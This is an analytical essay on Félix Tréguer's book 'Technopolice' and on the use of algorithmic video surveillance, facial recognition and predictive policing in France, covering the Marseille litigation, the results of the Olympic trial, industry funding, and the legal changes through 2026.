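# Félix Tréguer's "Technopolice" (2024): a critique of AI in French policing

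## The book, its author and the Marseille investigation behind it

*Technopolice. La surveillance policière à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Police surveillance in the age of artificial intelligence") is a 233-page essay by Félix Tréguer, a French researcher and digital-rights activist, published by Éditions Divergences in 2024. Tréguer traces the entry of artificial intelligence into French policing to industrial policy, local trials and temporary laws that become lasting ones. He uses "Technopolice" to mean the combination of new surveillance technology and police power. It is also the name of a campaign he helped start in 2019.

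Julien Le Mauff's review, published in French in March 2025 and later in English as *A Panopticon for All*, describes the book as a blend of journalistic investigation and analysis of the arguments and struggles around police technology. The book combines personal accounts with theory, much of it from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about discipline through constant surveillance in *Discipline and Punish* (1975).

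Tréguer is a political scientist. His articles include a 2015 study of hackers and states in the journal *Droit et Société* and a 2017 one on French intelligence reform after Edward Snowden's leaks. His earlier book, *Contre-histoire d'Internet* (Fayard, 2019), tells the history of the Internet through states' attempts to control communication. He also belongs to La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association founded in 2008, and was its president in 2018. In its report on 2024, La Quadrature du Net (2025) credits the book to one of its members and lists it among the achievements of the Technopolice campaign. Tréguer therefore campaigns against projects that he also studies, and he went to court over one of them in Marseille.

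Algorithmic video surveillance (in French *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, or VSA) is software that analyses camera images to detect chosen objects, people, behaviour or events. It need not identify anyone. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns a similarity score for each possible match. Predictive policing uses software and past data to estimate where offences are likely or who may be involved, so that police can direct their attention accordingly. Police often call the places identified this way "hotspots".

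### The Big Data observatory

Le Mauff lists Marseille, Nice and Dijon among the local projects that the book examines. Tréguer recounts the investigation in a separate text, *Everybody Hates the Technopolice*. He recalls that in 2017 he and his colleagues still saw Chinese facial recognition and American predictive policing as fairly remote. Early in 2018 they noticed a press release from the city of Marseille about a "Smart City" project and asked the town hall for the administrative documents. The documents, which arrived a few weeks later, concerned an "Observatoire Big Data de la Tranquillité Publique" (Big Data observatory of public tranquillity).

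The city planned to combine databases from sources including the police, transport networks, hospitals and social media. Its staff would use them to analyse what had happened ("yesterday"), assess the current situation ("today") and anticipate what was likely to happen next ("tomorrow"). Tréguer sums this up as "predictive policing". He adds that the project received €600,000 from European funds for reducing regional inequalities.

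Sébastien Vinant, innovation director of Ineo Digital, the company building the tool, described it in milder terms. He told Gomet', a local news site, in January 2018 that the work consisted of looking for correlations. After a bicycle accident, for instance, analysts would ask when it happened, whether it was at a crossroads and whether the street lighting was working. Vinant also imagined using open data from the national statistics office to get an idea of a neighbourhood's social makeup.

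In its technical specification, the Ville de Marseille asked the contractor to hold workshops with the municipal police and a sociologist, and to settle what they could expect from the data. The specification's long list of possibilities includes "anticipation" and "prediction" alongside understanding, alerts and automation. The firm part of the contract covered the city's internal data. An optional second part covered data from outside partners, which would include hospitals and transport operators. Technopolice's *Lettre ouverte pour les élections municipales à Marseille*, an open letter from campaigners before the 2020 city elections, later cited a more definite aim, a "predictive algorithm" that would estimate the risk of incidents by place and time.

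The government gave yet another account of the observatory. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing member of parliament for the area, had asked about it in April 2018 in a written question, *Observatoire big data de la tranquillité publique à Marseille*. He listed among its sources the log entries and fines that the city's security department records, the camera network, hospital data and social-media posts. The interior ministry replied nearly twenty months later, in December 2019, that the observatory had been running since May and was in effect a mapping tool, which the city shared with the national police. The map showed the position and range of cameras, but not their footage. Users entered police operations, traffic conditions and the routes and times of demonstrations. The ministry wrote that the tool had so far excluded all personal data.

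This is a long way from hospital records and social media, and it is the best evidence that the observatory as first built was narrower than planned. But it is an official description by a partner in the project, and "to date" leaves room for expansion. By then, campaigners had also noted in Technopolice's *Marseille* discussion thread that the city claimed to have given up on including personal data. They found new agreements for exchanging data, notably with the prefecture, the state's local authority. They also remarked how often the policing of political demonstrations came up in the papers, which the ministry's reply supports.

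Even the starting date is uncertain. The ministry gave May, but according to the same thread, Caroline Pozmentier, the city politician in charge of the project, told the council that the platform had been live since 14 November. By then the observatory had been renamed M-Pulse.

La Quadrature du Net (2024) included M-Pulse in its French report on predictive policing, and La Quadrature du Net (2025) kept it as one of three main cases in the English edition, naming Engie Solutions as the city's partner. The tool's purpose had become more modest, or at least more specific. In *Predictive Policing in France*, the association describes it as a way to assess whether the municipal police deploy their officers suitably in public space. The same summary records that the authorities abandoned one French system, PredVol, and "paused" another, PAVED. It does not report that M-Pulse was abandoned or paused,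 but its inclusion does not prove that officers were still using it.

### The contract for video analysis

Marseille had a second project under way, which is better documented because La Quadrature sued. The city had run street cameras since 2012. In October 2015 it opened a tender for what it called "intelligent video protection", and on 2 November 2018 it awarded the contract to SNEF, a Marseille electrical engineering group. Clair Rivière's 2022 article for the local outlet Marsactu, *La Ville de Marseille développe la vidéosurveillance intelligente malgré son moratoire*, explains the reasoning. The city had nearly 1,500 cameras and an average of three municipal officers watching them at any one time. Software would alert the operators to events such as a vehicle in a pedestrian zone, someone spraying graffiti, illegal dumping or a crowd gathering in a square. It would also help officers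 search archived footage.

The first lawsuits failed on a preliminary point. In December 2019 the magazine *Télérama* reported that the system would start by the end of the year on about fifty cameras, and that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, had never heard of it. La Quadrature and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, went to court in January 2020 to stop the project. On 7 February the urgent-applications judge of the Tribunal administratif de Marseille, the local administrative court, dismissed their request because a press article did not establish that the city had taken a decision they could challenge. Three days later they filed another request with the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020), which the judge dismissed on 11 March. The only decision on record was to sign the 2018 contract.

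La Quadrature wrote to the city in the summer of 2020 asking it to terminate the contract, received no answer, and sued on 3 December. By then the Printemps marseillais, a left-wing alliance that had promised a moratorium on video surveillance, had taken over the city government. It suspended the design work in September 2020 but defended the contract in court. Rivière read the city's brief of August 2021, in which its lawyer described a research phase that was "not only theoretical, but also practical", with test cameras in place and software being installed. When Rivière asked about the contradiction, the press office replied that the project was suspended and that no intelligent video tool had gone into production.

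Tréguer represented La Quadrature at the hearing in May 2023. The association argued that the system had no legal basis and would process biometric data, that the city had not completed an assessment of its effects on privacy, and that the contract handed police work to a private company. The city answered that the software involved no biometrics and merely improved an existing camera system.

On 2 June the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) rejected the claim. An outsider to a public contract can have it ended only if a law obliges the authority to end it, the contract has a defect so serious that the judge must raise it unprompted, or its continuation is manifestly contrary to the general interest. The court found no transfer of police powers, since the software would only alert operators, who would still watch the images themselves. On the general interest, it accepted the city's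 account that the project had halted at the design stage. About fifty fixed cameras were running as a test, separate from the main network, and the system erased their footage within ten days. Only the project team could use the two computers in a dedicated room. The judges reasoned that even if the planned processing were excessive, the project was too far from full deployment to justify ending the contract yet. They held that La Quadrature could not use its remaining arguments in this type of case. The court therefore did not decide whether the software would be lawful across the whole camera network.

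The association appealed. In *Requête d'appel*, its lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2023), called the reasoning contradictory. He argued that if fifty cameras were filming the street under the contract, the city had not suspended the contract but had at most stopped adding cameras. He also cited the CNIL's position that the law on ordinary street cameras does not by itself authorise automated analysis of their images. It is unclear whether the appeal court ever ruled on these points.

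Neither side's public statements closely match the court record. In their open letter, campaigners wrote that intelligent video surveillance "had been deployed" in the city centre just before Christmas 2019, and that it would follow individuals through the streets. The court later described a test on a small, separate set of cameras. But the city's word "suspended" concealed that any test was taking place.

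### From Marseille to a national campaign

By the middle of 2018 La Quadrature was finding similar plans elsewhere. Someone passed it a draft agreement for a trial in Nice, where the defence company Thales led a group of fifteen companies and research organisations. The partners proposed to collect as much existing data as possible, identify "weak signals" of coming incidents and run the system from a command centre. In Valenciennes, Tréguer writes, the Chinese company Huawei was offering the local police free video-analysis tools to detect suspicious behaviour. The mayor of Saint-Étienne planned to install microphones in a working-class neighbourhood to detect suspicious noises. A drone would then film the scene before anyone decided whether to dispatch officers.

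Myrtille Picaud's academic study *Peur sur la ville* (2021) also groups projects in these four cities together, under the industry's term "Safe City", meaning the security side of the "smart city". Like La Quadrature, she describes video analysis together with platforms that combine municipal and national files. Before the Marseille documents came to light, La Quadrature had already warned of such command centres in *In France, Smart City Policing is Spreading Like Wildfire*, which traced Engie Ineo's first experiment to Nice in 2017.

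Tréguer and about half a dozen others launched the Technopolice campaign in September 2019, and La Quadrature coordinated it. Le Mauff counts some thirty associations in the initiative, including the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and a magistrates' union. In slides from February 2020, Technopolice campaigners present Marseille as the starting point and requests for administrative documents as their main tool against official secrecy. They had also set up a public forum, a database of the documents they obtained, and a secure channel for employees of public bodies and companies to leak more. The campaign was still growing in 2024, when new local groups formed in Lyon and Paris.

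According to Le Mauff, Tréguer recalls in the book that the interior ministry began using the name "technopolice" at almost the same time as activists, who meant it as an accusation. The ministry gave the name to a series of technical and operational conference days on internal security, which civil servants attended with representatives of large companies and start-ups.

Tréguer learned much of what he knows about these projects by opposing them. Few outsiders would have read the specification for a municipal database or spent three years in litigation over a camera contract. But opposing the projects skews his selection of cases, because campaigners against police technology look for alarming plans and have less reason to follow up the ones that cities quietly scale down. Procurement papers are also biased, since officials and suppliers write them when a project is at its most ambitious.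 They are good evidence of what a city wanted and was prepared to pay for, but establishing what it then switched on requires usage logs, audits or sworn statements. In Marseille, the most precise account of the cameras came from the defence the city had to write when La Quadrature took it to court.

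## How the surveillance systems work and what they change in police work

The judges in Marseille did not have to decide whether the city's video software worked. The trial that the French state ran around the 2024 Paris Olympics, under a 2023 law, provides better evidence on that question. Parliament required an evaluation, which a committee of academics, lawyers, members of parliament and representatives of the services using the software delivered in January 2025.

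### Algorithmic video surveillance

According to the Comité d’évaluation (2025), in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées*, the supplier first trains the software on many short video clips, each labelled to show whether it contains an event such as a person falling. Technicians then calibrate each camera on site. They outline the part of the picture to watch, choose the events to look for and set thresholds, such as more than ten people standing at a density of over five per square metre.

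Once in service, the software analyses the live stream and sends an alert when a scene meets those conditions. The alert gives the camera, the time and the type of event, but does not mark what triggered it. The operator has to find the cause in the picture, often using neighbouring cameras, and decide whether it matters. At RATP, the Paris transport company, operators passed credible alerts to a security control room, where staff decided whether to send a team. The software did not identify anyone, and it did not keep learning after installation.

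The Paris police, RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes tried it at 33 events in 2024, with about 800 cameras at the peak. Nearly all of them used software from one company, Wintics. The table gives RATP's own counts for the Olympics, the Paris police's for the Paralympics and SNCF's for 56 days across six events.

| Event | Alerts and share of false alerts | Committee's technical verdict |
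|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden zone | RATP 1,546 (21% false); SNCF 893 (26%) | Broadly satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police 21 (none false) | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd density | RATP 346 (12%); Paris police 401 (10%) | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police 2 (none false) | Uncertain, too few cases |
| Abandoned object | RATP 193 (78%); SNCF 629 (67%) | Very uneven |
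| Firearm | Cannes only, no count | Poor at first, then better |
| Fire | Paris police 7 (3 false) | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after calibration | Very unsatisfactory |

In Cannes the software reported a pavement as a fallen person, and people scratching their noses set off the firearm detector. More seriously, the abandoned-object detector sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people. Even correct alerts could be useless. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's system correctly reported during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment.

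The percentages in the table also make the software look slightly better than it was. They include false alarms but not missed events. Operators could have counted missed events only by watching the same streams themselves, which they seldom did. Cautious settings had a similar effect: RATP set the speed threshold for "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Games.

Very few alerts led to any action. During the Olympics, RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts and referred 14 to its control room. SNCF intervened three times in the same period, always for people in forbidden areas. At the Cannes film festival, the system produced 37,194 alarms. Officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Months later, at the Christmas market, municipal police responded to an alert at the funfair and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall.

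The Comité d'évaluation called the operational value "limited but real" and attributed the disappointing results partly to the heavy police presence during the Games. The software helped most where officers were too few to cover an area but near enough to reach it in time. The clearest example was an uninhabited island opposite the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. These circumstances are fairly narrow, and the software performed best at spotting people on railway tracks or in closed areas, which is quite different from countering the terrorist threat to big events that had justified the trial.

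Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the trial for the Senate in *Rapport d'information*. The Senate's summary of their report also calls the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. A National Assembly report likewise describes any judgement as premature.

### Facial recognition

Although the software in the Olympic trial could not identify people by their faces, the police had other software that could. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose revealed that the national police had been using video analysis software from the Israeli company Briefcam for years. La Quadrature du Net's *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* (2023) reports Disclose's finding that officers "actively used" the software's facial recognition option.

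Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are, on a scale chosen by the software's maker. In a case from Tréguer's book, as Le Mauff retells it, police arrested a young Roma woman for shoplifting, and the software calculated a "69% similarity" between her and someone under an order to leave France. The two did not look alike, but the young woman ended up facing a deportation order. Le Mauff names neither the software nor the date, so the case is hard to check.

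The chance that two pictures with a 69% similarity score show the same person can be far from 69%, because it also depends on how often strangers score that high and on how many faces the software has searched. Suppose one pair of strangers in 100,000 scores 69 or more. A search through 8 million photographs would then return about 80 strangers. Even if the right person were in the file and also scored that high, a candidate picked at random from the results would have a 1 in 81 chance of being that person. With the same threshold, a search through 1,000 photographs would return a stranger only about once in a hundred attempts.

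In a separate essay, Tréguer writes that the TAJ, the police file of criminal records, contains about eight million photographs. The file held 9 million suspects' records in 2018 and, according to Disclose figures reported by La Quadrature du Net, now holds 16.9 million. Searches have grown faster, and Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* gives 375,000 for 2019 and nearly a million for 2024. Tréguer's figure for 2020 is 400,000, which falls between the two.

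One likely reason is that officers no longer need a computer at the station. Since January 2022, the NEO work phones used by police officers and gendarmes (members of the military force that polices much of rural France) have included face-matching software connected to the TAJ. On 16 March 2026, Disclose reported that officers were using it on people they stopped in the street, outside the procedures the law allows. In *Reconnaissance faciale policière*, a written question to the interior minister, the member of parliament Bernalicis lists the evidence as testimony, internal documents and technical demonstrations.

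One of the witnesses was Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police stopped in central Marseille in April 2025. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) reports that officers photographed him and did not need to see his papers. They let him go once they saw that he was a legal resident.

The police's own inspectorate supports the witnesses' accounts, though witnesses can be wrong about what an officer does with a phone. Its 2023 report, quoted by Biometric Update, said that officers "very frequently" used the file during identity checks on public streets. Nobody can tell how many of the million searches were unlawful. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Reconnaissance faciale* (2026), even the lawful searches rest on a thin legal basis, a short mention in a 2012 decree.

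In April 2026 the minister said that the practice was forbidden and instructions had gone out to end it. A later written question on the Assemblée nationale's website cites a further investigation in which several officers admitted using the function daily, and some said they had received no recent order to stop. It also mentions a video, filmed in Paris on 19 May, of an officer photographing someone and comparing the face with the TAJ on the spot. La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports that by November the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, had announced that facial recognition would help identify participants in the current protest movement.

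All this emerged after the book was published, and it supports Tréguer's claim that facial recognition was already a widespread police practice. The practice falls short of the "permanent and universal" identity check he warns about, a phrase he takes from a gendarmerie research note, because an officer still has to stop someone and raise a phone, and the search finds only people in the file.

### Predictive policing

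Predictive policing starts from a list of crimes that the police have recorded. Florian Gauthier, who developed PredVol, a French system for car theft, has explained how he built it, and La Quadrature du Net's *La police prédictive en France* (2024) sets out the steps. A database listed the coordinates and date of each theft from the previous three years. The software assigned each theft to one of the small districts, of about 2,000 inhabitants, that the national statistics office uses. It then added more than 600 facts about the district, such as unemployment and average age, along with the weather and any thefts nearby in the preceding days. From these it estimated a risk for each place and coloured a map to show patrols where to go first. Gauthier tried three algorithms and kept the simplest, which did about as well as the others.

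Police and gendarmes tested PredVol for six months in 2016 in the Oise, north of Paris. (The report that gives this location names Val-d'Oise, a neighbouring département, in its introduction.) They already knew most of what it predicted. One of them called it a "ridiculous experiment", and another source complained that the software's districts matched nothing on the ground. The developers removed the predictions and kept a plain map of past thefts.

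The gendarmerie's own system, PAVED, lasted longer. It covered burglaries as well as car thefts and used nine years of records and fifteen social indicators, including income, education, nationality and immigration. Commanders, not patrols, used it to decide how many people to send where. Its chief designer, Colonel Patrick Perrot, said its forecasts for the coming week were better than those for the next day, which were unreliable because offences took too long to reach the database. The gendarmerie tested PAVED in eleven départements from October 2017 to April 2019, planning to extend it nationwide, but then paused it without publishing an evaluation. La Quadrature du Net cites two economists, Yann Lecorps and Gaspard Tissandier, who found that car thefts fell in the test areas by roughly 68 to 114 a year in each département, while burglaries did not change significantly. Extra patrols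 may explain the fall, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

The Paris police tool uses a method from Rutgers University called Risk Terrain Modeling. It scores places by their surroundings, such as street lighting, metro stations, bars and cash machines, and apparently leaves out data on the residents. It is unclear whether the tool is still in use, because La Quadrature writes that the Paris police use it but also groups it with systems that seem "abandoned or secondary".

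Critics worry most about police activity producing the data that then directs the police. In an invented example, districts A and B each have 100 offences a year. Each patrol records five of them and deters nobody. The police happen to start with six of their ten patrols in A. Every year the software ranks the district with more recorded offences first, and the chief moves one more patrol there.

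| Year | Patrols in A and B | Offences recorded in A and B | Actual offences in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 100 and 100 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 100 and 100 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 100 and 100 |

By the third year A looks four times as criminal as B, though their residents behave the same way. The gap grows because of the rule for moving patrols. If the chief kept patrols in proportion to recorded offences, the original gap would persist but not widen.

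The loop is strongest for offences that police discover on patrol, such as drug possession. Victims report more than 90% of car thefts, wherever the patrols are, so PredVol was less exposed to it than a map of drug offences would have been. The danger is real in principle, but nobody has measured it in France. La Quadrature du Net has one source who says he saw the effect in poor neighbourhoods, and the association says that proof would need more research.

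PredPol, the American program that made predictive policing famous, is now mainly of historical interest. The Los Angeles police were among the first to use it. According to Tréguer, they suspended another system, LASER, in April 2019, after an internal inquiry found that it used random and racist criteria to score how dangerous individuals were. A year later they also dropped PredPol, which they considered too expensive and not effective enough.

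### What the tools do to police officers

According to Le Mauff's summary, Tréguer argues on pages 101 to 140 that the technology puts pressure on how officers behave, obliges them to keep entering data into databases and strengthens a management culture built on numbers. He argues that police work becomes largely data handling and that relations with the public become less human.

The management part of this claim has good support. Cécile Godé, Sébastien Brion and Amélie Bohas followed fourteen gendarmerie officers throughout the PAVED test. La Quadrature du Net reports that they found PAVED helped with planning patrols but disappointed those who hoped to catch offenders in the act. Officers who liked it valued it more for smoother management than for its predictions. Tréguer notes in his essay that supervisors in Los Angeles could use GPS in patrol cars to check how long officers spent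 in a hotspot. Police unions refused to let them switch the GPS on.

The evidence is mixed on whether these systems reduce data entry. During the Olympic trial, Paris police operators kept an Excel file by hand because the law required a log of every alarm and the software could not produce one. In Cannes, only municipal police officers could legally handle the alerts, so nine of them took turns at the screen during the festival, one per shift, when the city might have preferred to have them outside. But Smart Police, a program that the company Edicia sells to municipal forces, lets officers write reports on their phones instead of returning to the station. According to a press account quoted by La Quadrature du Net, it cuts the time needed to issue a parking fine from two minutes to 30 seconds. The program also shows headquarters where every officer is.

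Less evidence supports the claim about the public. Ahmed's experience is consistent with it, since officers pointed phones at him where they might once have asked who he was. But preventive stops cause resentment even without software, and showing how much the phones add would require comparing stops with and without them.

### Weak tools with strong effects

Critics of these systems tend to say both that they do not work and that they give the police dangerous power. Both can be true, because in several cases the power did not depend on accuracy. The young Roma woman was in trouble because the match was wrong. One of La Quadrature du Net's sources says that Colonel Perrot showed PAVED's maps to prosecutors to persuade them to authorise identity checks and vehicle searches in the areas marked as risky. If so, an unevaluated forecast helped to justify coercive powers, and it would have done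 so even if the map had been wrong. Tréguer also quotes the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police for five years and concluded that they had adopted big data under pressure to keep up with other institutions, without proof that it made them more efficient.

The book's image of a panopticon, in which everyone is identifiable all the time, depends on technology that works. An operator facing 37,194 alarms, most of them pointless, is not watching everyone. The language of total control greatly exaggerated what video analysis could do in 2024, but it was closer to the facts for facial recognition.

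The objection that the software performs poorly also won't hold for long. Cannes got noticeably better results in its second round of tests just by placing cameras lower and setting them up more carefully. The Comité d'évaluation expected the next generation of products, which combine language models with image analysis, to be technically very strong and harder to regulate. RATP staff were already suggesting further uses, such as detecting fights and tracking individuals without biometrics, and one wanted help finding unlicensed street sellers. Software that did all this reliably would weaken the objection about wasted money but make the one about power more serious. La Quadrature du Net has in effect chosen the objection about power, since it demands a ban on facial recognition rather than improvements to its design or regulation.

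## How industry and the state fund, promote and normalise the systems

Disappointing results have not put the French authorities off this software. In his essay, Tréguer explains this largely by economics, calling industrial policy the main force behind police technology in France. Public money pays for research, companies then test their products in towns cheaply or for free, and deployment follows. In the book, according to Le Mauff's summary, Tréguer also argues that companies and their political allies press for exceptions to privacy law, which governments grant as trials that turn into lasting powers.

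### Research money and cheap trials

Tréguer describes a "capture" of public research funding (pp. 37–47). According to Le Mauff, the money comes from European research and regional grants, the public investment bank Bpifrance and the French tax credit for research.

The essay's English translation gives the wrong figures for European funding. It puts the European Commission's security research funding at €3.8 million in 2007–2013 and €8 million in 2014–2020. Yet Thales alone received €28.5 million in the earlier period, according to *Market Forces*, a 2017 report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch that the essay cites. "Million" should evidently be "billion", but Statewatch's €8 billion covers EU security spending in general, including border control, police funds and agencies such as Europol. Research accounted for €1.7 billion, up from €1.4 billion in the earlier period.

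Security budgets as a whole roughly doubled, while research money grew by about a fifth. An announcement of the report, copied on the link-sharing site Seenthis, says the budgets rose from "under €4 billion to almost €8 billion". The €8 billion total depends on which budgets are counted. The four that Statewatch lists add up to €11 billion, or about €8 billion without the fund for asylum and migration.

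Companies received €552 million, about 40% of the first €1.4 billion. Industry also advised the Commission on what to fund. A former senior employee of the Italian arms company Finmeccanica chaired the Commission's advisory group on security research, and its members included people with ties to Airbus and the biometrics company Morpho. But the programme produced little that police forces could buy. Statewatch reports that only 11% of projects registered any intellectual property, and that the main success the official evaluation found was better contact between suppliers and public agencies.

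Nice is the best French example of public money supporting a local trial. The Safe City project led by Thales cost €25 million over three years, of which the public bank Bpifrance provided about €11 million. Some of this was in repayable advances, so the final cost to the public may have been lower. In Saint-Étienne, the national agency for urban renewal helped to pay for the microphones. Marseille's observatory received European money meant for poorer regions. Statewatch found a far larger grant of that kind in Romania, where the intelligence service won more than €26 million for an "anti-fraud" system that included a database of 50 to 60 million identity photographs.

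Elsewhere, companies bore the cost themselves. Huawei offered Valenciennes its technology for free, and Tréguer mentions a similar offer from IBM in Toulouse. The police get new tools, while the company can adapt its product to real streets and get officers used to it. Tréguer thinks this is how the technology becomes part of the routine of people who "never actually asked for" it.

Public money explains why there are so many trials better than it explains which ones last. Tréguer writes, "Naturally, after research and experimentation, comes the time for deployment," but the forecasts of PAVED and PredVol never went into general use, and Marseille was still only testing its video software in 2023.

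### Where companies and the state meet

Tréguer calls the association of public and private actors around these projects an "interstitial field" (p. 145). Le Mauff explains that the field's boundaries are blurred and that its shared structures seem to steer public money and purchasing towards industrial ends. One example is the interior ministry's "technopolice" conference days, where civil servants met companies.

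People also move between industry and government. Cédric O was an executive at the aerospace and defence group Safran before he became secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2019 he told *Le Monde* that France needed to experiment with facial recognition so that "our industry" could progress. This is good evidence for Tréguer, because a minister gave an industrial reason for experimenting with a technology that has obvious police uses.

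A more recent example is the Continuum Lab, a think tank for the security and justice professions that the mutual insurer INTÉRIALE founded in 2021 with six partners. Farde (2025) worked with a Sciences Po research centre on the Lab's study of public opinion, *Les Français et les technologies de sécurité*. The contributors included the justice minister, the head of the national police and Laurent Nuñez, then prefect of police in Paris and later the interior minister behind the RIPOST security law of summer 2026.

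The think tank proposed loosening the constitutional rules on experiments, so that authorities can test new tools more easily, and creating a fund to help local authorities pay for them, with European, regional or ministry support. These proposals closely resemble the process Tréguer describes. However, the contributors made their case in public and under their own names. The interior ministry also has its own reasons for wanting these tools, so a shared platform doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

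### Exceptions in European law

Pages 165 to 182 of the book deal with pressure to weaken an EU ban on facial recognition. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people from live footage. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

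The Act permits searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. Under Article 26, police looking for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify someone on the basis of verifiable facts. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), an amendment has postponed these and other duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for some systems to August 2028.

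It is harder to tell how much of this resulted from lobbying. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification with no exceptions, and the member states' governments negotiated the exceptions back in. But the Commission's first draft in 2021 had included similar exceptions, so the pressure seems to have preserved them rather than created them. The ban also never covered algorithmic video surveillance of the kind used at the Olympics, since that software does not identify people.

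Tréguer also criticises regulatory sandboxes, which relax or adapt legal rules to allow trials of a technology. As Le Mauff summarises the argument, governments used to justify exceptions by citing an urgent threat to public order, and now also cite the need to foster innovation. Tréguer sees such concessions as a "trading of legal sovereignty" (p. 173), a phrase he takes from the researchers Benjamin Lemoine and Antoine Vauchez.

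Le Mauff describes sandboxes as exempt from personal data law, which is too strong for the main French cases. Since 2021, the CNIL has run a sandbox in which its staff advise selected projects without exempting them from the law. In the 2023 law on the Olympic trial, Parliament kept data protection rules in force and prohibited facial recognition and all other biometric processing. But it allowed a new kind of analysis in public places before anyone knew whether it was useful.

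### The CNIL's two roles

According to Tréguer, the CNIL has gone from restraining companies to helping them comply. He cites the researcher Anne Bellon, who found that changes in data law, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), created a "new compliance market" in which the CNIL participates fully. He also quotes Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament and CNIL commissioner who strongly supports video surveillance. Latombe said approvingly that the CNIL "has opened its chakras" and now considers "social, technological, and economic realities" (p. 163).

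Closeness to industry and the GDPR are both possible reasons why the CNIL spends more of its time giving advice. French law often used to require organisations to ask the CNIL for permission before starting a project. Since the GDPR took effect in 2018, they have had to assess most projects themselves, so the CNIL would do more advising whatever it thought of the companies.

The CNIL has also objected to several of these systems. In October 2019 it told the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region that facial recognition at the gates of two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, was neither necessary nor proportionate. Tréguer writes that the region had defended the plan as a response to staff cuts. The administrative court in Marseille cancelled the pilot in February 2020. The CNIL also warned Saint-Étienne in October 2019 that its microphones would be unlawful, and the city gave them up. In December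 2024 the CNIL issued formal notices to the interior ministry and several municipalities over their use of video analysis software.

The CNIL has had less success with shops. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found software that looks for shoplifters' movements to be illegal, and that shops are still installing it on a massive scale. The CNIL can evidently stop a single project at a school, but it has much more trouble with a product that thousands of private buyers want. When it objects that no law authorises a system, Parliament can also pass one. Tréguer's description of the CNIL as a "compliance tool" is therefore partly right, but the CNIL has done more to restrain these systems than that label suggests.

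### The supporters' case

Supporters of the technology usually cite staff shortages first, as Marseille did with its cameras. Gilles Bachelier, who chairs the Continuum Lab, argues in the preface to Farde's study that technology supports people rather than replacing them and frees them from repetitive work. A 2026 bill on the Sénat's website presents algorithmic video surveillance as a way to process more images without biometric surveillance. The shortage is real, but so few of the Olympic alerts led to action that the software's ability to make up for it remains unproven.

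Latombe's contribution to the study is about sovereignty. He argues that a technology can be called a security technology only if the data it uses is not subject to foreign laws, and that France must therefore prioritise support for its own suppliers. He also criticises several services, including the Paris and Marseille police and the gendarmerie, for using Briefcam outside the legal framework. He wants Parliament to legislate sooner, with rules that are precise but open to revision, though he admits that many of its members don't yet understand the subject well enough.

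Choosing a French supplier would reduce the risk of foreign access to police data, but it would do little to address objections to the French police identifying people in the street.

The study also cites a survey as evidence of public support. The polling company OpinionWay questioned 3,438 people aged 18 to 75 in June 2024. Laurent Michel, the think tank's director, describes their trust in security technology as "real and massive", but it was conditional on public bodies using the tools under strict rules. An organisation with an interest in the result commissioned the survey, and the interviews took place before the Olympics, when most people had little experience of the software.

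Tréguer notes that officials worry about the "social acceptability" of police technology, and that a 2020 government white paper recommended "long-term pedagogy" to overcome resistance. He compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water, but adds that a zoologist disproved the story in 2002, since the frog does jump out.

The best argument for trials under legal safeguards is that they produce evidence. Without the Olympic trial and its compulsory evaluation, critics would know much less about how often the software fails. The strength of this argument depends on whether that evidence affected what Parliament did next.

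### The Olympic trial, 2023 to 2026

Critics use the term "small-steps strategy" for introducing a surveillance power as a limited trial and then extending it. The book came out before the trial's first end date, so later events are a fair test of the prediction that it would be extended. The prediction was not especially bold, because the government soon announced that it wanted to keep the software permanently.

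| Date | Legal step | End of trial | Where police could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Article 10 of the Olympic law | 31 March 2025 | Sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk |
| April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes out an extension | Already expired | Nowhere under the trial |
| March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 | Events again |
| Summer 2026 | RIPOST law | 31 December 2030 | Events and a ministerial list of exposed sites |

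The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld Article 10 on 17 May 2023 with a reservation. Under that reservation, the prefect who authorises each use must end the authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security, but on 24 April 2025 the Council removed the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited that decision in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not assess the software's merits, but the trial still lapsed for almost a year.

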